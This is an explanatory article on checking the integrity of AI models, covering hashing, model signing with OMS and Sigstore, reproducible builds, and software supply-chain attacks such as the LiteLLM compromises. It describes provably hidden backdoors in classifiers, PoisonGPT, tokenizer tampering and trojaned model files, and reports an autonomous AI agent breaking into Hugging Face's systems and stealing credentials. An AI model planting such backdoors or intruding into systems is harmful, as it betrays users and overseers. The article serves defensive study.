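# Verifying the integrity of AI models: weights, training data, software dependencies and hosted APIs

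## What can be verified about a model, and what each check proves

A large language model is a program that produces text, and most of its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Makers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and run, while makers of hosted models keep the weights on their own machines and sell access through a network interface (an API). Either way, the user depends on something that other people made and several parties handled before it arrived. Integrity verification means checking that a model is what its maker claims it to be. The methods come mostly from software security, where they are older and work better, and each proves less than the word "verified" suggests.

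A hospital might use one model of each kind. It downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers to summarise patient records, and it pays for a hosted model that staff use to draft letters. The hospital has every file the publisher released for the open-weight model. It has none of the hosted model's files and can only send text and receive text back.

### What lies behind one answer

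When a doctor asks the downloaded model for a summary, the answer depends on a chain of artefacts, meaning any files or sets of files that go into a model or come out of making it. The first are the training data and the training code, which adjusts the weights until they fit the data. That code uses software packages that other people wrote and maintain. Training produces the weights, which are useless without two much smaller artefacts: a configuration, which gives the shape of the network, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces that the network takes as input. Serving software, which has its own packages, loads the weights, configuration and tokenizer and returns the text. The answer also depends on the hardware, because the last digits of a calculation can differ from one chip to the next.

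There is a fair chance that the hospital does not run the published weights. People who run models on their own machines typically use a quantised copy, usually made by a third party, which stores the weights in fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026), a study of such copies, treats the tokenizer and the chat template (the pattern that wraps a user's message before it reaches the network) as inputs that a check has to cover alongside the weights. The template needs checking because an attacker can put a backdoor in it without changing any weights.

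Even a downloaded model can have many makers. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) lists dataset providers, the maker of the base model, firms that fine-tune it for a specific task, firms that quantise it, and whoever operates it. Spoczynski and Melara criticise current practice for checking little beyond the model file. A compromised library or driver can then change what the model does while the file passes every test. Poisoned training data can also go undetected, because the damage was already in the file when someone first took its fingerprint.

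### Hashes, signatures and records

That fingerprint is a hash, a short value of fixed length that is computed from a file and changes if any bit of the file changes. The hospital can hash the weights it downloaded and compare the result with the value on the publisher's website. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that hashing a 100 GB model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor. The comparison is only as reliable as the source of the published value, because someone who breaks into the website and replaces the file can usually replace the hash too.

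A signature removes that weakness. The publisher generates two linked keys, keeps one secret and makes the other public. The publisher uses the secret key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages they chose. For a model, the message is normally a manifest, which lists each file and its hash, so one signature covers all the files.

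A signature alone shows that the holder of a key approved these exact bytes. An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact, such as "our scanner found no malware in the file with this hash". A provenance record is an attestation that describes where, how and from what the artefact was made. In remote attestation, the signing key is inside a processor and the statement describes the software that the processor has loaded.

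All of these depend on trusting someone's word, whereas a reproducible build can be checked by repeating it. Under the standard definition, given in *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, instructions and build environment gets files identical to the originals, bit for bit. If three strangers rebuild a program and all get the published hash, it hardly matters whether the publisher is honest about how it was built.

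The trust boundary is the point beyond which a user cannot check a claim and has to take someone's word for it. The hospital can move this boundary outwards for the downloaded model by using stronger checks. If it only has a hash from a website, it has to trust the website. With a signature, it has to trust the publisher, including its care with signing keys. With a full rebuild, it has to trust the inputs and its own tools. For the hosted model, the boundary is the hospital's own network connection, so the hospital cannot check any of the artefacts.

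### Five claims that people confuse

Someone who tells the hospital's board that the model "has been verified" could mean any of these:

1. These are the publisher's bytes.
2. This process made them.
3. These inputs went into them.
4. Anyone can remake them.
5. They behave safely.

Claim 1 can be true while claim 2 is false. Suppose an intruder alters the weights inside the publisher's cluster before release. The publisher then signs the altered file, and the signature checks out at the hospital. Liu and Tsai describe the same gap for quantised copies: a dishonest quantiser can validly sign a backdoored copy, and no signature links that copy to the weights it supposedly came from.

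Claim 2 can hold without claim 3. A provenance record might correctly name the training script and the machine that ran it but identify the data only as "clinical corpus, version 3", a label that stays the same when the contents change. Claim 3 can hold without claim 4 if the publisher has listed every dataset by hash but has no licence to share the datasets.

Claim 4 is the strongest of the technical claims. It makes claims 2 and 3 nearly redundant, because identical bytes behave identically whichever machine produced them. It does not support claim 5, because an exact rebuild from poisoned data reproduces the poisoned model.

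| Check | Publisher's bytes | This process | These inputs | Anyone can remake them | Safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matches a published value | Only if the published value is genuine | No | No | No | No |
| Valid signature on the manifest | Yes, if only the publisher controls the key | No | No | No | No |
| Signed provenance record | No, unless the publisher signed it | On the signer's word | On the signer's word, for inputs listed by hash | No | No |
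| Remote attestation | No | Which software ran, if the chip's key is sound | Only if that software hashes its inputs | No | No |
| Independent rebuild with identical bytes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for anyone who can get the inputs | No |
| Inspecting and testing the model | No | No | No | No | In part: it can find faults but not rule them out |

No row has a plain "yes" in the last column.

### Why reading the weights is no substitute

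The hospital has the weights of its downloaded model on disk, but it still has reason to use records and rebuilds because inspecting the weights may not reveal tampering. In a 2023 post on its security blog, Google called inspection insufficient to determine whether someone has injected bad behaviour, and compared it to looking for malware by reverse-engineering an executable. Inspecting weights is if anything harder, since an executable consists of instructions that a specialist can read one by one.

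*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this intuition formally. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a backdoor, a secret way to change the output. Changing the last digits of the requested amount in the right way makes the classifier approve the loan. The bank tests the classifier on applications it held back and finds it accurate, because inputs that trigger the backdoor almost never occur by chance.

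In the formal version, honest training returns a classifier *h* whose output is +1 or −1. Dishonest training returns a classifier *h′* and a key. Anyone with the key can change almost any input *x* into a nearby input *x′* such that *h′*(*x′*) = −*h′*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h′* from *h*. The strength of this guarantee depends on whether the algorithm is black-box, meaning it can only submit inputs and read outputs, or white-box, meaning it gets the full description of the classifier, including its weights.

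The black-box theorem applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original network and treats each input as a message with a signature attached. On ordinary inputs, the check fails and the network's output is unchanged. When an input carries a valid signature under the attacker's key, the checker determines the output. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. A white-box inspector might still notice the checker, which the construction does not hide.

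The white-box theorem hides everything, but for far fewer models. Its main case is random Fourier features, a method with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay that way:

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos( 2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ*) ) )

Here the *gᵢ* are random vectors, the *bᵢ* are random offsets, and training sets only the *wᵢ*. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and changes only the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution with a hidden periodic pattern. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of the cosine terms, which flips the decision. Distinguishing the patterned numbers from numbers drawn as prescribed is as hard as solving worst-case problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of post-quantum cryptography also relies on these problems being hard. A companion result covers random networks with one hidden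 layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, and relies on the hardness of a different problem, sparse principal component analysis.

The white-box theorem shows that even careful inspection of the weights will not always find a backdoor. It does not prove that anyone can hide such a backdoor in a large language model. Practical networks start from random weights and then change them through long training, which the theorem does not cover, and Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept. If the hospital rebuilt the model by repeating the training with the publisher's random numbers, it would reproduce the publisher's backdoor bit for bit. Random numbers therefore belong on the list of inputs, and someone other than the trainer has to supply them or vouch for them.

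*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the earlier result for attackers who can act only through the labels of poisoned training examples. A training procedure that installs a hidden trigger rule from labelled examples has, in effect, learned the rule from them. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule, so these attackers cannot install a rule that nobody can efficiently learn. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, attack and recovery both succeeded when the hidden rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

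That result is reassuring only under certain conditions. The defender needs a representative sample of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and having the weights does not provide one. The theorem is about recovering the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attackers who tamper with the training randomness or write into the weights directly. Kaneko puts the work of Goldwasser and colleagues in that excluded group, along with a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues, and cites Christiano and colleagues (2025) for backdoors that no defence can counter when the attacker chooses the function outright. For the hospital, the reassurance applies to a stranger who slipped bad examples into a public dataset, but not to a dishonest publisher or an intruder with access to the publisher's weights. Protection against those two has to come from signatures, records and rebuilds.

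### How ordinary software learned to check the artefact

Free software had a similar problem for decades. The source code was public, but most people installed ready-made binaries, and nobody really knew whether a given binary came from the published source. A signature did not help if an attacker had compromised the build machine, because the project would then sign the attacker's binary.

According to the Reproducible Builds project's *History*, engineers were building the GNU tools reproducibly in the early 1990s, but the practice was then largely forgotten. Bitcoin developers revived it in 2011 because their users wanted assurance that a download had not been altered to steal their money. After the surveillance disclosures of 2013, Mike Perry made the Tor Browser's builds reproducible because he feared malware that would attack the build process and reach millions of machines in one officially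 signed update. Debian, a large Linux distribution, took up the idea that summer. Its first mass rebuild, in September 2013, reproduced 24% of 5,240 packages. A second in January 2014 reproduced 67% of a somewhat larger set, and by early 2015 the share had passed 80%.

Volunteers spent most of their effort on the tedious work of finding and fixing each place where compilers and packaging tools wrote the date, the folder name or the order of files on disk into their output. They also introduced a file that records the build environment so that others can recreate it.

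The figure quoted in October 2026 for the share of Debian packages that are reproducible is over 96%, and Liu and Tsai cite it as the mark of a shift from "trust the publisher" to "verify the artifact". It comes from a Reproducible Builds test page that lists 33,222 packages, or 96.9%, as reproducible on standard 64-bit PC processors, and another 2.0% as building but with different output. That page covers bookworm, an older release that the project stopped testing after August 2025. For forky, the release now in preparation, the project's page for the same test gives 95.4%.

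These stress tests build each package twice under deliberately different conditions to expose hidden dependencies. A separate service tries to rebuild the packages that Debian distributes from their recorded environments, which is closer to what a user wants to know. Levsen put the service's result for forky in May 2026 at 97.2% on the same type of processor. A small program lists the packages on a user's own computer that nobody has managed to reproduce. Also in May 2026, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a package out of the next release if it is new and fails the rebuild, or if it used to pass and no longer does, though maintainers can ask for exceptions.

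Users who don't rebuild the software themselves still have to trust whoever does. Levsen, who has worked on the project since 2014, asks his audience whether they really want to put all their trust in him and urges them to run their own rebuilders. On claim 5, he says that insecure software that builds reproducibly is still insecure.

Google's post proposed applying the whole approach to models, with training as the "build" and the training data as a "dependency". The analogy works well for signatures and provenance records, but less well for rebuilding. Training draws on random numbers, depends on datasets that may not be public, and uses calculations tuned to particular hardware, all of which Spoczynski and Melara name as obstacles to a reproducible build. Cost is another obstacle, since a volunteer can rebuild a Debian package on a spare computer, but very few organisations could afford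 to train a large model a second time to compare hashes.

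## Signing model files and checking the signature

Of the five claims, "these are the publisher's bytes" is the easiest for the hospital to check, because a finished tool exists. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that maintains security tools for open-source software, released version 1.0 of its model-signing program in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) explained in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the program was needed because Hugging Face and Kaggle, two hubs for downloading open-weight models, gave no indication that an uploaded model matched what came out of training. Two months later, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) announced the file format as a standard that other tools can use, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

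### From four files to one signature

Suppose the hospital's model has four files: two shards of weights, a configuration and a tokenizer. Publishers split weights into shards partly because hubs limit file sizes. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) reported that Hugging Face limited files to 50 GB and recommended about 20 GB.

The signing program first hashes each file, typically with SHA-256, and writes every path and hash into a manifest. It then turns the manifest into an in-toto statement, a general format for claims about software. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines the statement's fields: the version of the format, the subject (the artefacts the claim covers, with their hashes), the type of claim, and the claim itself.

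Next, the program signs the statement and puts the statement and signature together in a DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), so nobody has to keep track of two files. It then adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything as a Sigstore bundle. Sigstore is a free signing service, but the bundle has the same layout when a publisher signs without it. The bundle is a small separate file, named `model.sig` by default. Because the signature is detached, the four model files stay unchanged and the method works for any model format.

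One signature over the whole list is safer than four separate ones. If each file had its own signature, someone could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. The list also lets a user check only some of the files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), mentions hubs that offer the same model in several formats when a user needs only one.

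To verify, the hospital's program checks the signature on the statement, takes the expected hashes from it, hashes the files on disk and compares. Here an attacker has changed one byte of the tokenizer (the hashes are invented and cut to six digits):

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the hospital's copy |
|---|---|---|
| `model-00001-of-00002.safetensors` | 8f3ac1 | 8f3ac1 |
| `model-00002-of-00002.safetensors` | 27d90e | 27d90e |
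| `config.json` | c45b72 | c45b72 |
| `tokenizer.json` | b7e04d | 19c6a2 |

A single mismatch makes the whole model fail verification. The attacker could write 19c6a2 into the manifest, but then the signature would no longer match the statement. A missing file also causes a failure. When Red Hat deleted the configuration from a signed copy of one of IBM's Granite models, the program reported a signature mismatch.

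Added files also matter, since a script placed next to the weights can do as much harm as altered weights. IBM tells Granite users to make sure nobody has added, removed or modified any file before they verify. Its verification command skips Git's own folder and one Git settings file. Skipped files are unprotected, so the list of exceptions should stay that short.

The attacker can also sign the altered manifest with a different key. The resulting bundle is valid, but its signature is not the publisher's.

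### Whose key it is

OMS lets the publisher choose the key. The main options differ in what the publisher must protect and what the hospital must know beforehand.

| Method | What the publisher protects | What the verifier has to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | A private key | The publisher's public key | The key does not name its owner |
| Certificate chain | A private key, with a certificate that names its owner | Which certificate authority to trust, and which owner to expect | A stolen key works until verifiers learn of the theft or the certificate expires |
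| Hardware key | A device that keeps the private key inside it | The public key or certificate | An intruder on the connected computer may still be able to request signatures |
| Sigstore | An account with an identity provider | The account name and the provider | Whoever controls the account can sign |

With a bare key, the hospital must get the public key from somewhere other than the download. Otherwise, an attacker could supply a model signed with their own key, include the matching public key, and pass the check. Hardware keys can be combined with the first two methods. OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1* supports them through PKCS #11, a standard interface for such devices.

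With Sigstore, the signer doesn't need to keep a long-lived private key. The person or automated job signing the model logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and receives an identity token, a short signed record of who logged in. The signing program generates a new pair of keys and sends the token and proof of the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio returns a certificate that ties the key to the account. The program signs the model, enters the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public transparency log, and deletes the private key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method as the default for models, with a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.

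The hospital can still verify the model a year later, long after the certificate has expired, because the log entry includes the time of signing and the verifier only needs to confirm that the certificate was valid then.

A transparency log is a list that anyone can read and that its operator can only add to. It is usually a Merkle tree. The log hashes its entries, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, covers the whole list. To prove that an entry is in the list, the log supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path from that entry to the root. A proof for a list of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries. The verifier uses them to recompute the root and compares the result with the root the operator signed. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the root, and anyone who had kept an earlier signed root could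 prove the change.

None of this stops a thief who has taken over the publisher's account. Under Sigstore's *Security model*, a valid token from a trusted provider is sufficient proof that the requester owns the identity, so the thief gets a genuine certificate. Fulcio must publish every certificate it issues, and verifiers must reject any that is not in the log. The publisher can therefore find certificates it never requested, if it monitors the log. Sigstore's announcement claims that the log prevents a rogue insider from passing off new models as the company's own, but the insider can still do so with a certificate that appears in the log.

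### Why the verifier must name the signer

Anyone with a Google account can use Sigstore to put a valid signature on any file, so a valid signature proves very little unless the user checks who made it. The verification command therefore requires the user to specify the signer's expected identity. It also requires the identity provider, because an account name means little unless the user knows which service authenticated it. IBM's published command specifies an IBM email address and IBM's login service. CoSAI recommends that organisations keep a policy of accepted identities and check the signer against it before they check the files.

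Software that checks a model's signature also needs to check that the signer is the expected publisher. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered an open model called GPT-J so that it gave a false answer about the first person on the moon and otherwise behaved normally. Mithril uploaded the altered model, PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under the name of the original publisher, EleutherAI, with one letter missing. Mithril could have signed that model, and software that accepted any valid signature would have accepted it.

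Criminals have since done much the same. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI model page whose loading script installed software that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Within 18 hours, the copy reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. The attackers probably inflated those numbers, so popularity is a poor guide to who published a model.

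The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. If that description had named the correct signing identity, they could have replaced it with their own. The hospital therefore has to get the expected identity from another source, such as the publisher's website. It should also record which publishers sign their models, because an attacker who cannot forge a signature can delete it, and any verifier that allows unsigned models will still accept the model.

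### What hashing costs, and the gap before loading

Checking a signature takes milliseconds, but hashing the weights takes longer because every byte has to be read and processed. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) hashed GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and took up 8.6 GB in their tests. This took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, about 0.33 GB per second, hashing 100 GB would take about five minutes.

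Sentry hashes the weights on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. Ordinary hashing processes a file in sequence because each step depends on the one before. Sentry instead cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. The fastest version, which reads weights already in GPU memory, was between 11 and 269 times faster than hashing on the ordinary processor (CPU). The largest gain was for GPT2-XL with a hash function called SHA3. In that case, hashing the model works out to take a tenth of a second or less, at a rate of at least 86 GB per second.

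The GPU speedup is smaller for SHA-256, the usual choice for model signatures, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Across Sentry's designs and test models, the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 30 times on the main test GPU, though one data-centre GPU reached 52 times on GPT2-XL. These figures somewhat overstate the GPU's advantage because the baseline hashed the model sequentially on a 64-core machine, and a tree of hashes would let those cores share the work.

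Spoczynski and Melara make larger claims for their own GPU method but support them with estimates, not measured throughput. The estimates are not quite consistent. They estimate that an ordinary processor would take 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which implies 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. At that speed 100 GB would take about a minute, not the several minutes they estimate in the figure quoted above. They also expect GPU hashing to need less than a millisecond per gigabyte, yet by their own figures just moving a gigabyte into the GPU takes about 30 milliseconds. A few minutes at each start matters little to the hospital, which loads one model and leaves it running. A firm that reloads hundreds of models a day has more reason to want the GPU version.

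Slow checks also tempt people to verify files once and trust the result for weeks. If the hospital verifies its files on Monday and loads them on Friday, anyone who can write to the disk has four days to change them. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. CoSAI advises verifying files right after download and again immediately before loading, and OpenSSF recommends verifying them each time someone uses the model.

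An attacker can exploit even a very short gap between checking a file and loading it. Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for loading image-generating models, has a safeguard against running unreviewed code from a repository. The library made two requests to the hub, but the safeguard checked only the response to the first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that the security firm Zafran measured about 0.3 seconds between the requests. An attacker who controlled a popular repository could briefly swap in a malicious configuration and affect some of the people downloading at the time. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in May 2026 by moving the safeguard to the step that loads the code. Although this safeguard did not check signatures, a program that does must also check the same bytes it is about to use.

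Sentry follows this principle for weights, because it hashes them after they have arrived in GPU memory, but it does not hash the configuration or tokenizer, which need their own check. A Merkle tree gives a different value from an ordinary hash of the same file, so the publisher has to sign the tree's value and the hospital cannot reuse the hashes in an existing manifest. Sentry also copies the publisher's private signing key into GPU memory, so the publisher cannot use a key that never leaves the device that stores it. Someone who can write to GPU memory can still alter the weights after the check.

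### What a valid signature lets through

Signing fails most simply when a publisher signs a bad model. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows trojan at the end of files in GGUF, a common format for running models locally. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model would print the command that unpacks the trojan. Signatures on both versions would have been valid, because the publisher was the attacker. A user who had pinned the hash of the first version would have rejected the second, but would already have had the dormant trojan on disk.

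An honest publisher can also sign a bad model, as in the earlier example of weights altered before release. The person responsible may be an insider. Gan and Ghodsi cite a case at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, where an intern sabotaged internal models. For this reason, CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible and again at publication.

To an outsider, the theft of a key and the theft of an account look the same. CoSAI cites the 2020 breach of the software company SolarWinds as an example of what leaked signing keys can lead to. That attack is better known for the intruders altering the software before SolarWinds signed it, which a safer key would not have prevented. If a thief has a bare key, nobody can tell the thief's signatures from the publisher's. With Sigstore, the publisher can recover the account and look up which signatures appeared in the meantime, but it still has to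 tell the hospital which ones to reject.

Signing does not stop a distributor from serving an old version. If the publisher withdraws version 1 because of a flaw and releases version 2, the signature on version 1 remains valid. A dishonest hub, or anyone who controls the hospital's connection to it, can keep serving version 1. CoSAI's claim that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model is fair if the user verifies the files properly, but it does not cover old versions. The time in a transparency log shows when the publisher signed a version, not whether a newer one exists. Software archives can solve this by signing an index of current versions that expires after some days. Without such an index, the hospital has to learn from the publisher which version is current and compare its hash with that of the downloaded file.

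In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that when someone deletes a Hugging Face account, another person can register the same name and recreate its models. Programs that fetch a model by name then download the newcomer's files without any warning. Unit 42 demonstrated this on the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A signature check stops the attack if the hospital expects a particular signer, because the newcomer controls the repository name but not the publisher's signing account. The check fails if the hospital accepts the repository name as proof of identity. An email address on an abandoned domain has a similar weakness, since someone else may be able to register the domain.

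The remaining failure is a signature that covers too little. HiddenLayer, a company that studies attacks on AI systems, described an example in May 2026. The tokenizer also turns the numbers the model produces back into text. Divyanshu (2026) points out in *Tokenizer Tampering* that this mapping is the last step before the output reaches the user or a program that acts on it. Someone who swaps two entries in the tokenizer file changes the output without touching the weights. At the hospital, swapping "increase" and "decrease" would reverse the advice in a summary, but every test of the weights would still pass.

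The attack also works on text going into the model, which the tokenizer converts to numbers. NVIDIA gives the example of the instruction "deny all unauthorized users". If an attacker assigns "deny" the number that belongs to "allow", the model receives the opposite instruction. The attacker needs only write access to the repository or to the folder on the user's machine where the library keeps downloaded files. *Tampered tokenizers*, an account of HiddenLayer's work by the security consultancy ControlPlane, adds that the attack works with three common model formats and persists after fine-tuning. No public scanner could detect it at the time. An altered tokenizer has the same structure as a legitimate one, so a scanner has little to look for, but a hash comparison detects the change immediately.

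A model's configuration file needs the same protection as its weights. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* describes a flaw in the most widely used model-loading library that let a configuration file run an attacker's code, even with the recommended security setting on. Checking a manifest that lists only the weights would not detect this attack.

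### Who signs models

NVIDIA has adopted model signing most extensively. It says in the CoSAI guidance that all of its own models published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 have come with OMS signatures. IBM signs Granite models with Sigstore but still calls the feature experimental.

The project's documents from 2025 describe plans for Kaggle and Hugging Face. Sigstore proposed that hubs verify signatures at upload and show the result on the model's page, and Red Hat listed integration with Hugging Face as a future hope. Publishers can sign models without a hub's help, since the signature is just another file in the repository. But users then have to find out that the signature exists, look up the correct signer's identity and run the check themselves. The original publisher's signature also doesn't cover quantised copies.

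### Hugging Face after the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 an intruder had access to Hugging Face's production systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous AI agent system that got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters. Infosecurity Magazine later attributed the breach to OpenAI's models. Anyone who had downloaded a model that month urgently needed to know whether the files on the hub were still the ones their publishers had uploaded.

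Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that it hosts). It made a stronger claim about its own published packages and container images (ready-made software environments), which it said had been "verified clean". The disclosure does not describe the method behind either claim, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. HiddenLayer has since published an analysis of artefacts that the agent left in public repositories. This does not contradict the first claim, because leaving files in a repository is different from altering someone else's model.

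If the model is signed, the hospital can download the files again and verify them against the publisher's identity without relying on Hugging Face. Even an intruder with full control of the hub could not have forged the signature without the publisher's key or account. If the model is unsigned, the hospital can compare the current files with a copy it made before the intrusion. An old Git clone may be enough even without the weights, because Git's system for large files keeps a SHA-256 hash of each one. A hash that the publisher posted on its own website would also work.

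If the hospital has none of these, it can only compare one thing it got from Hugging Face with another. The statement about packages and container images is even harder to test, because Hugging Face built that software itself. A signature on it would also come from Hugging Face, whose systems the intruder had entered.

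## Checking the software that trains, loads and serves the model

The hospital needs a program to load its signed weights. That program can read the weights, the patient records and any passwords it needs for other systems, and it consists mostly of packages that strangers wrote. Suppose staff reach both the downloaded model and the hosted one through LiteLLM, an open-source program that provides one interface to many models. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026 and again in October, and the signature on the hospital's model would have stayed valid both times.

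### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's program for scanning software for known flaws. In late February, according to Trend Micro, an intruder exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's own project and stole an access token, effectively a password for programs. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and spent a few days replacing its credentials. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua's later admission that it had not revoked the old credentials all at once, so the attacker could have used a token that still worked to copy the new ones. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP released a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. The group also redirected almost every version tag of the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service.

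LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes each release. The build script installed the newest version of Trivy without a pinned version or a checksum, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. An exploited Trivy dependency exposed an API token, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public archive from which most Python users install packages. The attackers then published malicious releases of LiteLLM on PyPI.

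JFrog says that LiteLLM's pipeline downloaded the poisoned version automatically, and BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* credits the researcher Rami McCarthy with connecting the pipeline to the Trivy attack. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the company believes the compromise came from Trivy.

LiteLLM version 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI on 24 March at 10:39 UTC, and version 1.82.8 soon after. The attacker had bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and uploaded both versions directly. Both contained malware that collected passwords and keys and sent them to the attacker. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the malware ran even if nobody used LiteLLM. A researcher was the first to report the malware, after it severely disrupted their own machine.

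Accounts of the scale differ a lot. In LiteLLM's own account, *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff put the exposure at about 40 minutes. Willison (2026) links to an outside count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. Its figures are probably the best available, because it took the files down and has the server records. One victim may account for many downloads, since an automated build can fetch the same package many times a day.

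### October: a malicious release with a valid signature

After March, LiteLLM tightened its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed container images, immutable image tags, and a release account tied to one office laptop. But on 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0.

The cause goes back to May, when someone committed a master key to a public repository, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). The team noticed the mistake but never revoked the key, according to *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA). In October the attacker used the key to obtain a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, and then the tokens of two engineers. Earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could release a version together.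 The attacker triggered the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The altered workflow took its source code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen. PyPI served the resulting package for under two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times in that period.

### Pins, lockfiles and waiting

The two attacks are a useful test because one bypassed the pipeline and the other used it. The table covers the case where the hospital had pinned or locked an earlier version.

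| Defence | March: direct upload | October: hijacked pipeline | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version pin | Stops it | Stops it | New files added to the pinned release, and packages left unpinned |
| Lockfile with hashes | Stops it | Stops it | A bad release that was current when someone updated the lockfile |
| Three-day wait | Stops it | Stops it | Malware that nobody notices for three days |
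| PyPI attestation from the expected publisher | Stops it, if the project already issues attestations | Does not stop it | Anything the real pipeline publishes |
| SLSA provenance, with the source checked | Stops it, if the project already issues provenance | Stops the container image | Attacks that use the real repository |
| Rebuild from the official source | Stops it | Stops it | Malicious code in the official source |

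A pin is a line such as `litellm==1.82.6` that restricts the installer to that version. Users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. From that rate, PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of installs during the March attack were unpinned and took the newest version.

Pinning LiteLLM helps only those who know they use it. In the count Willison links to, 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had not pinned it in a way that would have excluded the compromised versions. The hospital could have installed one of those versions as a dependency of another package.

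A version number also doesn't guarantee that the installed files are always the same. PyPI does not let anyone replace a file, but someone with a stolen token could add one to an old release, such as a build for a type of computer the release had not covered, and the installer might use it instead of the original files. Willison quotes PyPI's July 2026 announcement that it now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days. PyPI knew of no case in which anyone had abused this.

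A lockfile closes that gap by listing every package, including the indirect ones, with its exact version and the hashes of its files. The installer rejects anything that doesn't match. According to PyPI, the popular command `pip freeze` does not produce a lockfile, because it records versions without hashes. The hashes also have to come from outside the package, because an attacker who can change the package can change any hashes stored inside it.

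An older attack on PyTorch, the library that most researchers use to train models, exploited how pip, the standard installer, chooses between package archives. The PyTorch team distributed its nightly test builds from its own server, including a component called torchtriton. In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. Pip checked both archives and installed the PyPI copy. Anyone who installed the Linux nightly build through pip between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package, which sent system details and private keys to the attacker once a program imported it. The PyTorch team renamed the component and reserved the new name on PyPI. A lockfile with the hash of the real torchtriton would have stopped the installation.

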